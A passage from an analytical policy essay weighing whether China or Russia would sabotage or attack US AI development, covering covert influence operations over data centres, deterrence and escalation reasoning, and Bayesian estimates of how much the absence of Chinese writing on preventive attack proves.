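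The evidence of covert political influence is firmer. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) cites an OpenAI report that people working on Beijing's behalf ran "covert influence operations" to manipulate the American debate about AI. FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tougher policies towards China, calls data centres a ripe subject for such interference.

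Chinese and Russian state media also publish openly about the electricity that American data centres use. *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, lists such stories in China's *Global Times* and *China Daily* and finds nearly identical material from Russia's RT. The RT material is one of the few Russian items that concern American AI development. However, foreign outlets may report high American electricity bills only to make the United States look bad.

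Any Chinese effect on opposition to American data centres was probably small. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that experts found the idea of China meaningfully driving that opposition far-fetched. Americans who live near a planned data centre have their own reasons to object. OpenAI, one of the accusers, needs data centres and benefits if the public associates opposition to them with Beijing.

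If Beijing is encouraging this opposition through propaganda, it risks little more than embarrassment and banned accounts, whereas an exposed attack on a laboratory could lead to war.

### Why nobody recommends an attack

The simplest explanation for the lack of Chinese and Russian texts recommending preventive action is that hardly anyone in either country wants it. Ding and Jiang propose remedies such as better Chinese AI and more hotlines, which fits this explanation. So does Mazarr's summary of research on Chinese officials and experts, who by most accounts see the competition as gradual and do not expect to fall profoundly behind at any one moment.

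But their calm may depend on doubts about AGI. A government has no reason to risk war over a technology that it expects to arrive late or to disappoint. China's official plans, which concentrate on spreading existing AI through the economy, are good evidence for this explanation. It is also the explanation that events could overturn fastest. If Chinese leaders came to expect American superintelligence within two years, their current lack of interest in attacking US AI development would be a poor guide to their actions.

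Even then, they might see no need for preventive action if they trusted their countermeasures. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable. The attacker could never test such a complicated operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command computers off outside networks. Chinese sceptics such as Jia and Wang make similar arguments about existing AI. If these arguments are right, China can protect its deterrent without attacking US AI development.

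Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Fear of a disarming strike could therefore lead to a preventive attack even if such a strike is impossible. Fearon's argument would calm Beijing only if its leaders' advisers accept it.

Even a worried government has a reason to hold back, because the United States might retaliate. Most Chinese missiles that can reach the mainland United States carry nuclear warheads, so Washington might mistake a conventional missile attack on data centres for the start of a nuclear war. Covert sabotage is safer as long as the victim cannot identify who did it, which helps explain why it comes before open attack in MAIM's escalation ladder.

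A rough calculation shows how doubt about AGI lowers the risk of retaliation that Chinese leaders would accept. Suppose they consider losing their deterrent as bad as a nuclear war. An attack makes sense only if the chance that American AI would destroy the deterrent, multiplied by the chance that the attack would prevent this, is greater than the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. If they put the danger from AI at 5 per cent and the chance of success at 50 per cent, the attack is worthwhile only if the risk of war is below 2.5 per cent. If they put the danger from AI at 50 per cent, they would accept a risk of up to 25 per cent. A government that has always avoided attacking the United States could therefore change its mind because it sees AI as more dangerous, even if it fears war as much as before.

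Censorship may also hide such views. A Chinese officer who favoured sabotaging American laboratories could not expect to publish a plan for it, particularly while Beijing was negotiating with Washington about AI. But censorship is unlikely to explain the whole absence of such writing. Chinese editors published a paper on disabling an American company's satellites and an article saying AGI makes it best to strike first. An abstract essay on whether states might attack each other's AI projects would not obviously be more sensitive.

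The explanations can all be partly true. Doubt about AGI probably matters most at present, because it removes the motive for preventive action and so makes the other explanations less necessary. That judgement applies mainly to China. Too little Russian writing on AGI is available to tell whether Moscow is calm, distracted by Ukraine or keeping quiet.

### How much the silence proves

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, helps to show how little the silence proves. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent belief that a government is willing to take preventive action against American AI in some circumstances. A willing government would probably keep this out of print, so the analyst puts the chance of silence at 70 per cent if the government is willing and 98 per cent if it is not. The belief after finding no such text is

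0.10 × 0.70 ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 7.4 per cent

Silence lowers the probability that a government is willing to take preventive action only from 10 per cent to about 7, because the government was likely to stay silent whether or not it was willing. These percentages are invented, but the drop will be similarly small whenever a willing government would usually stay silent.

Finding nothing proves even less when the search is poor. The three Chinese searches looked for replies to MAIM. There was no separate search of Chinese military journals for articles on attacking AI, and none of Russian sources. Classified plans and internal journals are inaccessible in both countries. If such a search would find only three in ten of the relevant texts, the chance of finding nothing rises to 91 per cent for a government willing to take preventive action and 99.4 per cent for an unwilling one.

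Silence is stronger evidence against a policy of open deterrence. MAIM deters only if Washington knows that sabotage is likely, so a government that wanted to deter would have to make the threat known. Suppose such a government would stay silent only 20 per cent of the time.

| Analyst's assumption | Chance of silence if the claim is true | Chance of silence if it is false | Belief, starting from 10% |
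|---|---|---|---|
| The government is willing to act; a thorough search | 70% | 98% | 7.4% |
| The government is willing to act; a search that finds three texts in ten | 91% | 99.4% | 9.2% |
| The government openly threatens sabotage to deter | 20% | 98% | 2.2% |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be ambiguous, and that a minor act of sabotage can serve as a warning. A government could also make the threat in private. But if Beijing already had a policy of deterring the US from building superintelligence, there would probably be some trace of it in its official statements on AI. Those statements have instead dealt with human control, cooperation and fair competition.

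Finding one clear text in favour of preventive action would change the estimate much more than finding none does. On the analyst's original figures, a willing government would produce such a text 30 per cent of the time and an unwilling one 2 per cent of the time, so finding one would raise the probability that the government is willing from 10 per cent to about 63 per cent. The text would have to come from someone with authority, such as a senior officer writing in a military journal. A blogger's call to bomb data centres would hardly change the estimate, since every large country has bloggers with such views.
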